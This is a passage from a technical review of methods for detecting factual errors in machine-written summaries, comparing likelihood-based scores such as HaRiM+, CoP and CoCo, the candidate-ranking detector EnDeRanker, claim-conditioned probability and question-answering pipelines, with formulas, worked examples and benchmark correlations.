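Son, Park and colleagues (2022), in *HaRiM+*, do use an empty source. They adapted a term that translation researchers had added to training to discourage the decoder from relying on its own earlier words instead of the source. Let $p_t$ be the probability of a token with the source and $q_t$ its probability with an empty one. The hallucination risk, or HaRiM, is

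$$\text{HaRiM} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} (1 - p_t)\,\bigl(1 - (p_t - q_t)\bigr)$$

The second factor is large when the source adds little to the prior, or even makes the token less likely. The first factor gives more weight to tokens that are improbable anyway. The final score is the ordinary likelihood score minus seven times the risk:

$$\text{HaRiM}^{+} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_t - 7 \cdot \text{HaRiM}$$

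Son and colleagues tried seven weights between 0.1 and 20 and picked 7 mainly for its correlation with human judgments, so the method does depend partly on labelled data.

In the example, the risk is 0.09 for "Oslo", 0.85 for "jets" and 0.88 for "sister". With the log probability and the weight of 7, the scores are −0.99, −8.46 and −8.48. The error, "sister", has the lowest score, but by only 0.02. When the prior $q_t$ is near zero, the risk is almost exactly $(1 - p_t)^2$, which depends only on the plain probability. Even for "sister", a $q_t$ of 0.08 only raises the risk from 0.81 to 0.88. Son and colleagues also observe that the risk depends strongly on $p_t$, although they found that including $q_t$ helped.

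To check whether the empty source estimates the prior well enough, they computed the risk once with it and once with a separate language model, and the two versions correlated at 0.997. But if $q_t$ has little influence on the risk, the correlation would be high even if the empty source gave a poor estimate.

HaRiM+ improves slightly on plain likelihood. With the same BART model, the Pearson correlation (again times 100) rises from 67.3 to 67.9 on QAGS-CNN, from 56.1 to 58.1 on the CNN/DailyMail part of FRANK, and from 8.0 to 8.7 on QAGS-XSUM. The gain is larger for the consistency ratings in SummEval, from 24.9 to 31.7.

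An example from Son and colleagues shows the score's weakness with intrinsic errors. Nine-year-old Frankie Franz watched a video of the footballer Martin Montoya shooting a ball through a basketball hoop. When they replaced Frankie's name in the reference summary with Montoya's, so that it said Montoya had watched the video, the score rose slightly, by 0.05. When they instead negated the sentence to say that Frankie had not watched the video, the score fell by 0.36.

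### CoP: adding the summary to the input

She and colleagues object to masking for two reasons. It is hard to decide which words to mask, and a text full of masks isn't fluent, so the second run differs from the first in more than its facts. Their method, CoP ("controlling the preference"), leaves the source as it is and adds the summary itself to the encoder's input. Forced decoding then scores the same summary again. With $s$ for the added copy of the summary, the score of a token is

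$$\text{CoP}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token with a high value is suspicious. The score for a whole summary is the average over its tokens with the sign reversed. In terms of mutual information, CoP measures how much information the summary contains about its own words beyond what the source already contains.

A supported token should gain little because the source has already made it likely, and the summary only repeats the information. "Oslo" starts at a probability of 0.70, so its log probability can rise by at most 0.36. An unsupported token can gain much more, because the added summary supplies the information missing from the source. Using the numbers in the table, "Oslo" gains 0.31, "jets" 1.32 and "sister" 2.08.

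"Jets" gains less than "sister" because the example assumes that "jets" remains a somewhat unlikely verb even when the model can read it in the input. This is how CoP is supposed to filter out odd wording. If the model simply copied the summary and "jets" also rose to 0.80, "jets" would gain 2.30 and CoP would flag it first. In the extreme case where the second run makes every token certain, the CoP score is the plain log probability with the sign reversed.

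A token's CoP score therefore can never exceed its negative log probability from the first run, so at the same cut-off, CoP flags only tokens that plain likelihood would also flag. It can reduce false alarms on correct words, but it can't catch an error like "private elevator" if the model gave it a high probability in the first run. With fewer false alarms, however, a developer can lower the cut-off and find more errors.

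She and colleagues give an example of such a false alarm. One summary, about the search for a missing man, has the phrase "in the republic of Ireland" twice in a row, which is clumsy but correct. Another summary wrongly says that Uganda held Uganda to a draw. CoP scores the correct summary higher (−2.28 against −4.12), but CoCo scores the wrong one higher (−2.87 against −4.45). The CoCo figures can't be on the scale of the published formula, whose values lie between −1 and 1, but only the order matters here.

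The added text can also target a class of error. For entity errors, She and colleagues append a list of the names and other entities in the summary, and count those tokens double in the average. For coreference errors, they follow each pronoun with the name it refers to, and count the pronouns double. For the summary "Vanessa called and she booked the flight", the added text has "Vanessa" after "she". The additions should mostly raise the probability of tokens with the targeted kind of error.

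They tested this on the CNN/DailyMail part of FRANK, again with Pearson correlations times 100:

| Class of error | BARTScore | CoP, summary only | CoP, targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 32.58 | 33.32 | 34.66 |
| Coreference | 29.29 | 34.77 | 35.47 |

Most of the improvement for coreference comes from CoP itself, not the special prompt. The entity prompt isn't very specific to entity errors either, since it raised the correlation for them by 1.3 points and the correlation for content from outside the article by 2.6.

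The main test of CoP is at the level of tokens, because a developer who wants to mark errors needs to know which words are wrong. The test uses XSum summaries written by four older systems, in which Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark the unsupported words. CoP's F1 averaged 63.54 across the four systems, against 58.90 for the plain token likelihood from the same BART model. CoP scored higher on every system, by between 2.5 and 6.8 points. Plain likelihood was only slightly better than a baseline built on matching synonyms, which scored 58.75. CoP can also learn part of its prompt from labelled examples, which raises F1 further.

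This is the best evidence that a contrastive score helps, because the two methods differ only in the subtraction. The gain also makes sense here because the scoring model was trained on CNN/DailyMail. It probably assigns low probability to much of the wording in XSum summaries because of their style, and CoP should correct for some of that.

### Whether the correction beats plain likelihood

The results for whole summaries are harder to interpret. She and colleagues compared CoP with both BARTScore and CoCo (Pearson, times 100):

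| Method | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSUM | FRANK-CNN | FRANK-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 71.43 | 22.65 | 55.84 | 17.43 |
| CoCo | 58.84 | 24.08 | – | – |
| CoP | 73.02 | 26.63 | 56.09 | 22.77 |

BARTScore, which subtracts nothing from its score, beats CoCo by more than 12 points on QAGS-CNN. CoCo leads by only 1.4 points on QAGS-XSUM, and that lead could easily be chance, because a correlation this low on 239 summaries has a standard error of about 6 points. Taken at face value, the table suggests that CoCo's correction does more harm than good.

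The comparison isn't fair, though. The two CoCo figures match those Xie and colleagues published, so She and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the method. The set-ups clearly differed, because the question-answering detector QAGS gets 31.39 in the CoCo paper and 54.53 in the CoP paper on the same 235 summaries. For QAGS-XSUM, Xie and colleagues also used a BART model fine-tuned on XSum, while the BARTScore model was trained on CNN/DailyMail, so even CoCo's small lead may come from the training data.

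In *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model*, Jia, Ren and colleagues (2023) reran the three corrections with BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. Their version of HaRiM is the risk term without the added likelihood.

| Method | FRANK-CNN | QAGS-CNN | SummEval | FRANK-XSUM | QAGS-XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 56.1 | 67.3 | 24.9 | 17.4 | 8.0 |
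| CoCo, sentences masked | 60.9 | 71.7 | 39.4 | 16.3 | 16.5 |
| CoCo, document masked | 59.9 | 71.6 | 39.1 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| HaRiM | 61.0 | 67.4 | 42.7 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| CoP | 56.1 | 73.0 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 26.6 |

Here CoCo beats BARTScore on QAGS-CNN by more than 4 points, and the version that masks the whole document is ahead on all five collections. So most of the earlier gap probably came from the set-up. CoCo's score with sentence masks rose from 58.84 to 71.7 on the same summaries with nominally the same scoring model, a change larger than the gap itself.

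The baseline's reported score also varies between papers. On QAGS-CNN, BARTScore gets 67.3 here, 71.43 in the CoP paper and 73.5 in the original paper by Yuan and colleagues. None of the corrections beats 73.5. On QAGS-XSUM, the baseline ranges from 8.0 to 22.65. A gain of a few points in one paper is therefore weak evidence unless the same group ran both methods in the same way, and even then 235 summaries is a small sample.

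CoCo's use of probabilities instead of log probabilities may also explain the gap, since it changes how much an error lowers the score. When "Berlin" replaced "Madrid" in Thompson and Post's sentence, the log probability of that token fell by 10.24. Its probability fell from about 0.90 to almost zero, which is hardly more than the fall for a correct but unusual word. This should make CoCo less sensitive to blatant errors.

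But the rerun doesn't support this as the main cause. CoCo and HaRiM, which both subtract probabilities, do better on FRANK-CNN and SummEval than BARTScore and CoP, which both use logarithms. Perhaps the average of the logarithms depends too much on a few very improbable tokens, many of them correct. If so, some of the apparent benefit of removing the prior could come from dropping the logarithm. The average of the plain probabilities, with nothing subtracted, would be a useful baseline, but the table doesn't include it. Other evidence on whether to use logarithms is mixed. Son and colleagues tried logarithmic and exponential forms of their difference and found no improvement, while Jia and colleagues found that removing the logarithm from their combined score hurt it badly on XSum summaries.

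The gains also shrink when the detector has to give a yes-or-no answer. On the six collections of the SummaC benchmark, Jia and colleagues report average balanced accuracies of 65.3% for BARTScore, 66.1% for HaRiM and 66.2% for CoP, all with BART. HaRiM is 10 points better than BARTScore on SummEval but worse on four of the other five collections.

Removing the prior in full, as mutual information does, seems to be a poor way to rate whole summaries. Jia and colleagues tested a weighted version of mutual information with the language model LLaMA, and its correlation on QAGS-CNN was only 11.9, compared with 74.3 for a CoP-style difference from the same model. This fits the worry that rare words dominate the score. When the researchers broke the results down by class of error, the CoP-style difference did best overall, and the scores that subtract the prior were at their best on content from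 outside the article. We would expect this if subtracting the prior helps with words that the summariser added, but does much less for words that it took from the source and put in the wrong place.

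## Ranking a suspect phrase against alternatives from the source

EnDeRanker, a detector by Zhu and colleagues, replaces one phrase of the summary with other phrases from the dialogue and checks whether the scoring model gives any of the new sentences a higher probability. The dialogue itself stays the same, unlike in contrastive scoring, which changes the input and keeps the summary fixed. EnDeRanker should help most with words that come from the source but are in the wrong place, errors that the corrections for the language prior handled badly.

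Ma and colleagues' tests with inserted errors give another, more general reason to expect this to work. They showed that likelihood works much better for comparing two versions of a summary than for judging one on its own. Usually there is only one version, so EnDeRanker creates the others.

### The four steps

1. Find the spans of interest. A standard language-processing library picks out the names, noun phrases and verbs in a summary sentence. (Names here include dates and other named entities.) A second program works out the grammatical role of each.
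2. Collect the candidate spans. For a name, these are all names of the same type in the dialogue, and for a person they include every speaker. For a noun phrase, they are all the noun phrases in the dialogue. For a verb, they are all its verbs, put into the same form as the original.
3. Score the sentence with each candidate in place. The score is the ordinary likelihood score of the whole sentence given the dialogue.
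4. Rank the original phrase among the candidates, highest score first. If it comes lower than the rank threshold, EnDeRanker flags it. With a threshold of 3, fourth place or lower counts as an error.

EnDeRanker does this for every span in the sentence and reports all the classes of error it finds. The class depends only on the grammatical role of the flagged phrase:

| Role in the sentence | Class of error |
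|---|---|
| Core participant (such as subject or object), if it is a pronoun | Coreference |
| Core participant, otherwise | Entity |
| Modifier, such as a time or place | Circumstance |
| Verb | Predicate |
| Anything else | Other |

The sentence "Lucas is waiting at the train station", from the airport chat, has a circumstance error, so "the train station" is the correct phrase to flag. A flag on "Lucas" would wrongly indicate an entity error, and a flag on "waiting" would wrongly indicate a predicate error.

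The table has no row for link errors, and words like "because" and "not" aren't spans of interest. If a summary wrongly adds or drops a negation, EnDeRanker can detect the error only indirectly, when the change lowers the rank of some other phrase.

The basic idea predates pretrained encoder-decoder models. *Numerically Grounded Language Models for Semantic Error Correction* (Spithourakis, Augenstein and Riedel, 2016) applied it to reports from a London heart and chest hospital. Such a report might call part of the heart "non dilated" when the measurements suggest "severely dilated". The candidates came from short handmade lists of easily confused words, such as "non", "mildly" and "severely". A language model trained on about 11,000 reports scored each version, and the system accepted a substitute whenever it made the report more probable, which is equivalent to a rank threshold of 1.

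Spithourakis and colleagues tested their models by inserting an error into each of 2,926 reports and mixing these with the correct originals. The best model found 95% of the errors, but its precision was only 60%, meaning it also flagged about 62% of the correct reports. Its F1 was 74, compared with 67 for flagging every report. The test also made detection easier, because the inserted errors came from the same lists as the candidates, so the right word was always available. With about 12 alternatives per report, it seems one of them often scored higher than a word that was already right, which is a good reason to use a looser threshold than 1.

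### Two cases at a threshold of 3

Zhu and colleagues show one success and one failure. The first is a sentence from a meeting summary, which says that the team agreed to have wood for the bottom of a product. Annotators had marked "the team" as an entity error. The second is "Frank will go mushroom picking with Avril," in which they had marked "mushroom picking" as an entity error.

| Rank | In place of "the team" | Score | In place of "mushroom picking" | Score |
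|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | industrial designer | −2.16 | horse racing | −2.16 |
| 2 | the design | −2.23 | mushroom picking | −2.23 |
| 3 | wood | −3.00 | the weekend | −3.51 |
| 4 | – | – | plans | −3.73 |
| 12 | participant | −3.17 | – | – |
| 13 | the team | −3.18 | – | – |

"The team" comes 13th, so EnDeRanker flags it, and since it is the subject of the sentence, the error class is correct too. But the ranking is odd, because a design and wood both rank above "the team" even though neither can agree to anything. The top two scores are also identical in the two cases, which may be a misprint. The correct result is therefore not good evidence that the scoring model can identify who agreed to what.

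In the second case, the correct phrase "horse racing" ranks first and the error ranks second, which is good enough to pass. Zhu and colleagues say the threshold is too high here and suggest setting a separate one for each span.

The problem seems more basic than that, because at a threshold of 3 EnDeRanker flags a wrong phrase only if at least three others rank above it. Here only "horse racing" and "mushroom picking" make sense after "Frank will go". Whenever an error is plausible and the dialogue contains just one better phrase, we expect the error to rank second. "Lucas has emailed the airport" is probably another example. The chat contains the right verb, "called", but "booked" and "said" fit the sentence worse than "emailed".

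It's worse for names. The candidates for a person's name are the other people in the dialogue, and a chat between two people may mention nobody else. A wrong name then can't rank lower than second. Zhu and colleagues used thresholds of 2 or 3, depending on the scoring model, so EnDeRanker would accept "Vanessa is waiting at the airport" even if the model were almost certain that it was Lucas. (It might escape this if it also ranked "Vanessa" as an ordinary noun phrase, against "students" and "the flight", but these are weak competitors for a name.)

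One could instead flag a phrase if any candidate beats it by more than some margin. This would work with two candidates as well as with twenty. Zhu and colleagues don't report trying it.

### What ranking cancels

Split the sentence into the words before the phrase, $a$, the phrase itself, $c$, and the words after it, $b$. Its total log probability given the dialogue $x$ is then

$$\log p(a \mid x) + \log p(c \mid a, x) + \log p(b \mid a, c, x)$$

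The first term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which total is highest. An awkward start to the sentence, or a dialogue that is hard to summarise, lowers every total equally. Differences like these between summaries made it hard to find one cut-off for different articles. The third term covers the same words each time, but their probability can change with the phrase, which helps to rank the candidates. "With Avril" is natural after "Frank will go horse racing", but not after "Frank will go the weekend".

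The length of a phrase affects its ranking because EnDeRanker divides the total log probability by the number of tokens. Suppose the sentence is "Anna flies to Oslo on Friday", and the six tokens other than "Oslo" have a total log probability of −9. "Oslo" adds −2, so the average over seven tokens is −1.57. "New York City" in its place adds −4 over three tokens, because "York" and "City" are easy to predict after "New". The average over nine tokens is then −1.44, so "New York City" ranks higher, although it is about seven times less probable as a phrase. Using the total instead of the average would fix this case but would generally favour short phrases.

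The comparison also doesn't cancel out differences in how common the phrases are. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking which North American nation has the most people. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", the language model GPT-3 assigns "USA" the higher probability. If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" gets the higher probability, because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A." A correct but unusual phrase in a summary has the same disadvantage against common phrases from the dialogue.

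They correct for this with a form of mutual information, dividing the probability of each option by its probability after a short neutral prompt. With the largest GPT-3 on a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy was 66.7% with the correction, 61.0% with the plain probability and 57.4% with the average log probability. On a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage, the average log probability did far better than the correction (77.2% against 53.5%). So it isn't clear which score would be best for ranking phrases.

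Still, mutual information may suit this task better than it suits whole summaries. Its main weakness there was that it credits a word merely for appearing in the source. Here the alternatives all come from the source, so they should get roughly the same credit. A phrase that the summariser made up would get none and would rightly drop down the ranking. This remains untested, because EnDeRanker uses the plain likelihood score.

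Some candidates are just as correct as the original. If a summary of the airport chat says that Vanessa will book "a seat", then "a flight", "the flight" and "another ticket" all fit. If three such candidates score higher than "a seat", EnDeRanker flags it even though it is correct. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that probability is split among wordings with the same meaning, which lowers the score of each.

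These false alarms add up, because a single flagged span marks the whole sentence as wrong. If each correct span has a 10% chance of ranking too low, a correct sentence with five spans has a 41% chance of at least one false alarm. The risk is probably higher for meetings than for chats. Meeting summary sentences average 25.7 tokens, against 11.3 for chats, so they contain more spans. The source texts are also more than twice as long, so each span is ranked against more alternatives. A single threshold for both will tend to be too strict for meetings and too lenient for chats.

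### When the right phrase isn't in the dialogue

The wrong summary of Lilly and Marshall's chat says that he "accepted" her offer. The right verb, "rejected", isn't in the chat, so EnDeRanker can't use it as a candidate and has to compare "accepted" with verbs like "went", "let" and "paid".

None of these is a natural way to end a sentence about an offer, so "accepted" probably ranks first or second and passes. The scoring model might well give "rejected" a higher probability than "accepted", but EnDeRanker never compares the two. In the correct summary, "rejected" is ranked against the same weak alternatives and probably passes too, in which case the method would give both summaries the same result.

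This is probably common in dialogue. Summaries use verbs like "offer", "refuse" and "agree" to describe what speakers do when they say things like "my treat" or "can't". Even the correct summary uses "offered", which doesn't appear in the chat.

A missing phrase is an even bigger problem for systems that correct errors. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a close forerunner of EnDeRanker for news summaries. Their system finds names and numbers in the summary that aren't in the article, replaces them with others of the same type from the article, and keeps the version that scores best. The scores come from a BART classifier trained on artificially damaged summaries, not from likelihood.

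Experts judged 95 of the summaries that the system changed. The share that were faithful to the article rose from 24% to 60%, but the share with an intrinsic error also rose, from 2% to 29%. One summary said that the German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died at 87. The article didn't contain this number, so the system replaced it with 39.

This is a terrible correction, especially since Kohl really was 87, but it counts as a correct detection under the definition used here because the article doesn't support the number. The method can detect an error without finding a correct replacement, as long as enough wrong alternatives score higher than the original phrase. On annotated XSum summaries from four older systems, the selection model of Chen and colleagues identified faulty summaries with a precision of 80 to 88% and a recall of 38 to 62%. They attribute the limited recall partly to errors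 that don't involve names or numbers.

The Marshall case is harder because the wrong word fits well. Solving it requires candidates from outside the source, and the clinical word lists were one way to get them. *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (2026) similarly uses radiological knowledge to generate alternatives for phrases in descriptions of medical images. Each alternative, such as "right kidney" for "left kidney", can't be true of the same place as the original phrase. A list of opposites would supply "rejected" for "accepted", but it would have to cover everything people talk about in chats and meetings.

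### The test data

Zhu and colleagues tested EnDeRanker on DiaSumFact, a dataset they built for this purpose. They took 60 chats from SAMSum and 60 dialogues from QMSum, which contains meeting transcripts with questions about them. Each meeting "summary" answers one question, such as why the group chose a certain material. Five systems summarised the chats and three summarised the meetings, which gave 475 summaries with 1,340 usable sentences.

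A trial with crowd workers produced nothing useful, so the researchers recruited 12 students, nine of them doing PhDs in language processing. The students worked in six pairs. Both members of a pair labelled the same 20 dialogues separately, then met with one of the researchers to settle their differences. The pairs reached agreement on 99.7% of the sentences, and the researchers dropped the rest.

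The pairs agreed much less before these meetings. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged across the six pairs from 0.39 to 0.59 on whether a sentence contained an error and from 0.25 to 0.44 on the class of error. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes are therefore on sentences where trained people disagreed at first. Zhu and colleagues don't report what F1 a single student would get against the final labels, which would be a useful comparison because it's unreasonable to expect a detector to do much better.

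The labels for intrinsic and extrinsic errors are less well checked, because one researcher assigned them afterwards from the annotations and meeting notes.

### Results and two trivial baselines

Zhu and colleagues ran EnDeRanker with six scoring models. The third column below gives the range of their F1 scores. The last two columns are for a detector that always answers "no error" and one that reports every class of error in every sentence. The paper doesn't report these two columns, but they follow from its label counts. Link errors count as "other" here.

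| Class | Labels | EnDeRanker | Always "no error" | Always every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 853 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Entity | 256 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Predicate | 106 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Coreference | 62 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Circumstance | 48 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Other | 83 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Micro F1 | | 0.46–0.52 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
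| Macro F1 | | 0.21–0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The detector that always answers "no error" is right about 853 sentences and wrong about the other 487, and it misses all 555 error labels. (Some sentences have more than one.) Its micro F1 is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 853}{2 \cdot 853 + 487 + 555} \approx 0.62$$

which is higher than that of any version of EnDeRanker. Micro F1 rewards a detector for staying silent on this data, so this isn't as damning as it sounds. EnDeRanker does beat the baseline on macro F1, where the always-silent detector gets nothing for the five error classes.

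The comparison with the last column worries me more than the micro F1 does, if one wants to know whether the flags mean anything.

 

EnDeRanker does best on entity errors, but its F1 there is only slightly above the 0.32 from flagging every sentence. Its average F1 over the five error classes is between 0.12 and 0.16, depending on the scoring model, compared with 0.15 for flagging every sentence.

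The ranking still carries some information about errors, but not much. EnDeRanker scores about 0.7 on correct sentences, where a detector that flags everything would score zero. A detector that flagged entity errors in a random 40% of the sentences would have an F1 of about 0.26 for that class, well below EnDeRanker's.

The low figures for circumstance errors are consistent with the problem of short candidate lists. If a chat mentions only two times of day, a wrong one can't rank below second. The evidence is limited, however, because Zhu and colleagues averaged results over five parts of the data, each with only about ten circumstance errors, and the scores varied a lot between parts.

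The EnDeRanker paper describes its method as on par in macro F1 with two existing detectors that it adapts to the task. It advises against using the method in real applications without further improvement, and lists the lack of tests on other data as the main limitation.

### Later tests

Later work on dialogue summaries seems to have ignored EnDeRanker. *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* (2024), a follow-up with the same first author, describes detectors based on question answering, entailment and prompting large language models, but not candidate ranking.

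In *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) tested many detectors on DiaSumFact, but not EnDeRanker. They prompted language models with a description of each error class and asked which classes of error a summary contained. GPT-4o got an F1 of 0.60 on entity errors, 0.34 on predicate errors, 0.18 on circumstance errors and 0.10 on coreference errors. These scores aren't comparable with EnDeRanker's because Xu and colleagues judged whole summaries instead of sentences and changed the classes. A whole summary is more likely to contain an error of a given class, so a high F1 is easier to reach. Even so, the low scores on circumstance and coreference errors suggest that these classes are hard for other methods too.

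A second test would be easy to set up, because the annotators who corrected dialogue summaries for Gao and colleagues also marked the wrong words, using almost the same classes. One could run EnDeRanker on these summaries, and also count how often the corrected phrase appears in the dialogue to see how common the Marshall problem is.

Summaries by newer models would probably be harder for this method to check. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, about 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and another language model were plausible inferences without direct evidence, compared with 1% for BART. In one chat, Greg and Betsy discuss who will pick up Johnny, and GPT-4's summary calls him "their son". The dialogue contains no better phrase, and a scoring model would probably also give "son" a high probability.

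Of the language models' errors about who did what, 58% attributed something to the wrong person. For BART the figure was 5%, and most of its errors in this category were unclear pronouns. In a chat between two people, EnDeRanker can't flag a swapped name at a threshold of 2 or 3.

### Alternatives from the model instead of the source

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, also compare a word with its alternatives, but take them from the model's own predictions. At each word, they look at the ten most probable options. An entailment model compares the text up to that point with each option in place, and sorts the options into three groups:

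- Options that entail the original, such as synonyms, count as the same claim.
- Options that contradict it count as rival claims.
- Options that do neither would lead to a different kind of statement, and the method ignores them.

The score, claim-conditioned probability or CCP, is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to the original claim:

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{same claim}} p}{\sum_{\text{same claim}} p + \sum_{\text{rival claims}} p}$$

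Suppose a model given Marshall's chat assigns "accepted" a probability of 0.20, "agreed" 0.05, "rejected" 0.40, "declined" 0.15 and "laughed" 0.10. "Laughed" is excluded, so the CCP of "accepted" is (0.20 + 0.05)/0.80, or about 0.31. Synonyms no longer lower the word's score, nor do other valid continuations, and "rejected" can be an alternative even though it isn't in the chat. This addresses three of EnDeRanker's problems but relies on an entailment model.

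Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies that language models wrote without a source text. For three of the four models they tested in English, its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.71, which was 0.05 to 0.07 higher than the best alternative. For GPT-3.5, where they could get only five options per word, it was 0.58, against 0.54 for the best alternative. On 100 claims that people had checked, CCP reached 0.78, against 0.69 for the best alternative.

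CCP is less reliable when there is a source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 scores, including CCP, on several tasks. The scores were least informative on RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other texts in which people marked statements that the source doesn't support. CCP was among the best scores for texts by the model Mistral 7B, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.75 among texts of similar length. For two Llama 2 models, the same comparison put it near or below chance. For the larger of these, counting the tokens worked better than any of the 46 scores, with an AUC of 0.75, because longer texts contained more errors. All three models are small and old, so newer ones may behave differently.

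Agnimo and colleagues scored each text with the model that generated it. EnDeRanker normally uses a different model, which might help, since a model tends to assign high probability to its own mistakes. But Fadeeva and colleagues warn that a second model may have generated something entirely different, which distorts the scores.

### Asking the model about altered claims

Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Probing for Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changes whole claims instead of ranking phrases. The method creates four altered versions of a statement, for instance with a different person, date or number, and gets a language model's confidence in each. If $s$ is the statement and $C$ the set of altered versions, its sensitivity is

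$$\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \bigl| \text{Conf}(s) - \text{Conf}(c) \bigr|$$

Low sensitivity is supposed to indicate an error, because it means the model doesn't distinguish the statement from the false alternatives. Feng reports an F1 of 0.816, compared with 0.786 for the next best method, which compares several answers from the same model.

The formula takes the absolute difference, so it ignores which version the model rates as more likely. EnDeRanker avoids this flaw. Suppose a statement says the Berlin Wall fell in 1988, but the model rates 1989 as far more likely. The sensitivity to the altered date is then high, which would count as a sign of solid knowledge. Feng also combines sensitivity with a measure of variance, but doesn't give the exact rule.

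One of the published examples doesn't fit the explanation either. Feng says the method flagged a statement about the length of the Nile because its sensitivity was minimal, but the table lists a sensitivity of 0.72, the highest of the four examples. The test sets were also small (100, 200 and 50 items) and tested general knowledge instead of agreement with a source, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on summaries.

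Swapping names can also provide training data, though results so far are modest. *PARALLAX* (2026) trained a detector on the difference between a language model's internal states for a response and for a damaged copy of it. The detector scored 0.543 on RAGTruth when the damage was limited to name swaps, and 0.571 with four kinds of damage. These are probably AUC values, in which case both are close to guessing.

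### Filling a blank instead of ranking

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to hide the phrase and let a model fill the gap from the source. *Multi-Fact Correction in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2020) corrects summaries this way, masking one name at a time and selecting a replacement from the article. *Just ClozE!* (2022) uses the approach to detect errors, by comparing the original phrase with the one the model fills in.

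The model can expose a wrong phrase even if the phrase it fills in is also wrong, because the two still don't match and the summary gets a low score. Comparing the two phrases also removes the need for a rank threshold. In Frank's case, a model that filled the gap with "horse racing" would have exposed the error, even though only one phrase in the dialogue ranked above "mushroom picking".

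## Generating and answering questions instead

A question-answering pipeline resembles filling in a blank, except that it asks for the missing phrase with a full question. One model writes questions about the summary, and another answers them from the source. The pipeline then compares these answers with the summary and doesn't use the summary's probability. If an answer doesn't match, the summary probably contains an error.

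Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its word-overlap score. Wang and colleagues argue that questions avoid this problem because they concentrate on the parts of a text that carry its meaning. Each question is supposed to isolate one fact, so a wrong name isn't outweighed by twenty correct words. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) developed a very similar method, FEQA, at about the same time. They wanted to compare texts by who did what to whom, whatever the wording, and used question-answer pairs to list those facts.

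A reader can also see why two answers were judged a mismatch by looking at them alongside the question. Because the method compares only answers, it should penalize clumsy wording less than likelihood scoring, which marked down the correct sentence "Jason went school at University of Madrid". Clumsy wording can still affect the result if it leads to a bad question.

### From a summary to a verdict

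Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe the usual pipeline in five steps:

1. Select answer spans, usually all the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. Generate a question for each span, using the summary as context.
3. Answer each question from the summary, and discard the question if the result isn't the original span.
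4. Answer the remaining questions from the source. Most models can also return "no answer".
5. Compare each answer with the original span, and average the results.

If $a_i$ is a span, $q_i$ its question and $A(q_i, x)$ the answer from the source $x$, the score for $n$ questions is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sim}\bigl(a_i, A(q_i, x)\bigr)$$

The simplest useful similarity measure is word F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. It is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no words in common.

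In an example from Wang and colleagues, a news article reports that Usman Khan stabbed several people at Fishmongers' Hall in London, and that a member of the public sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. The summary names the attacker as Faisal Khan, places the attack in Cambridge and describes the fire extinguisher as one of his weapons. The last column of the table shows word F1, calculated without the word "a".

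| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |

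The average score is 0.38, so with a cut-off of 0.5, the summary is classified as containing an error. The individual scores are cruder than this overall result. The answer naming the wrong man scores 0.5 because the surname is right, which is not much less than the score for "Friday afternoon", which only adds a minor detail.

### How each stage can fail

The choice of spans limits which errors the pipeline can find. If it selects only names and noun phrases, it generates no questions whose answer is a verb or "not", although negation was one reason for using questions. Kamoi and colleagues found that about 26% of the unsupported words in their news summaries were outside names and noun phrases. A question about another span may still expose the error. If a summary wrongly says that Marshall accepted Lilly's offer, the pipeline might generate the question "Who accepted the offer?" The answering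 model should return "no answer", but if it returns "Marshall", the summary looks correct.

A question can also be too vague. In an example from Kamoi and colleagues, a summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, and the question is "Where was there heavy rain?" The question passes the filter because the summary names only one place, but the article names several, so a model could reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire". A longer question would be less vague but more likely to repeat an error from elsewhere in the summary, which would make it harder to tell which phrase is wrong.

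Even a clear question can get a wrong answer from the source. One summary correctly says that archaeologists used DNA samples to study whether ancient Egyptians had domesticated ibises. The question "Archaeologists have used what to determine whether the birds were domesticated?" got the answer "hatchery structures". When the question was reworded to begin "What are archeologists using", the answer was "DNA samples". The pipeline is therefore also sensitive to wording, but in the question rather than the summary.

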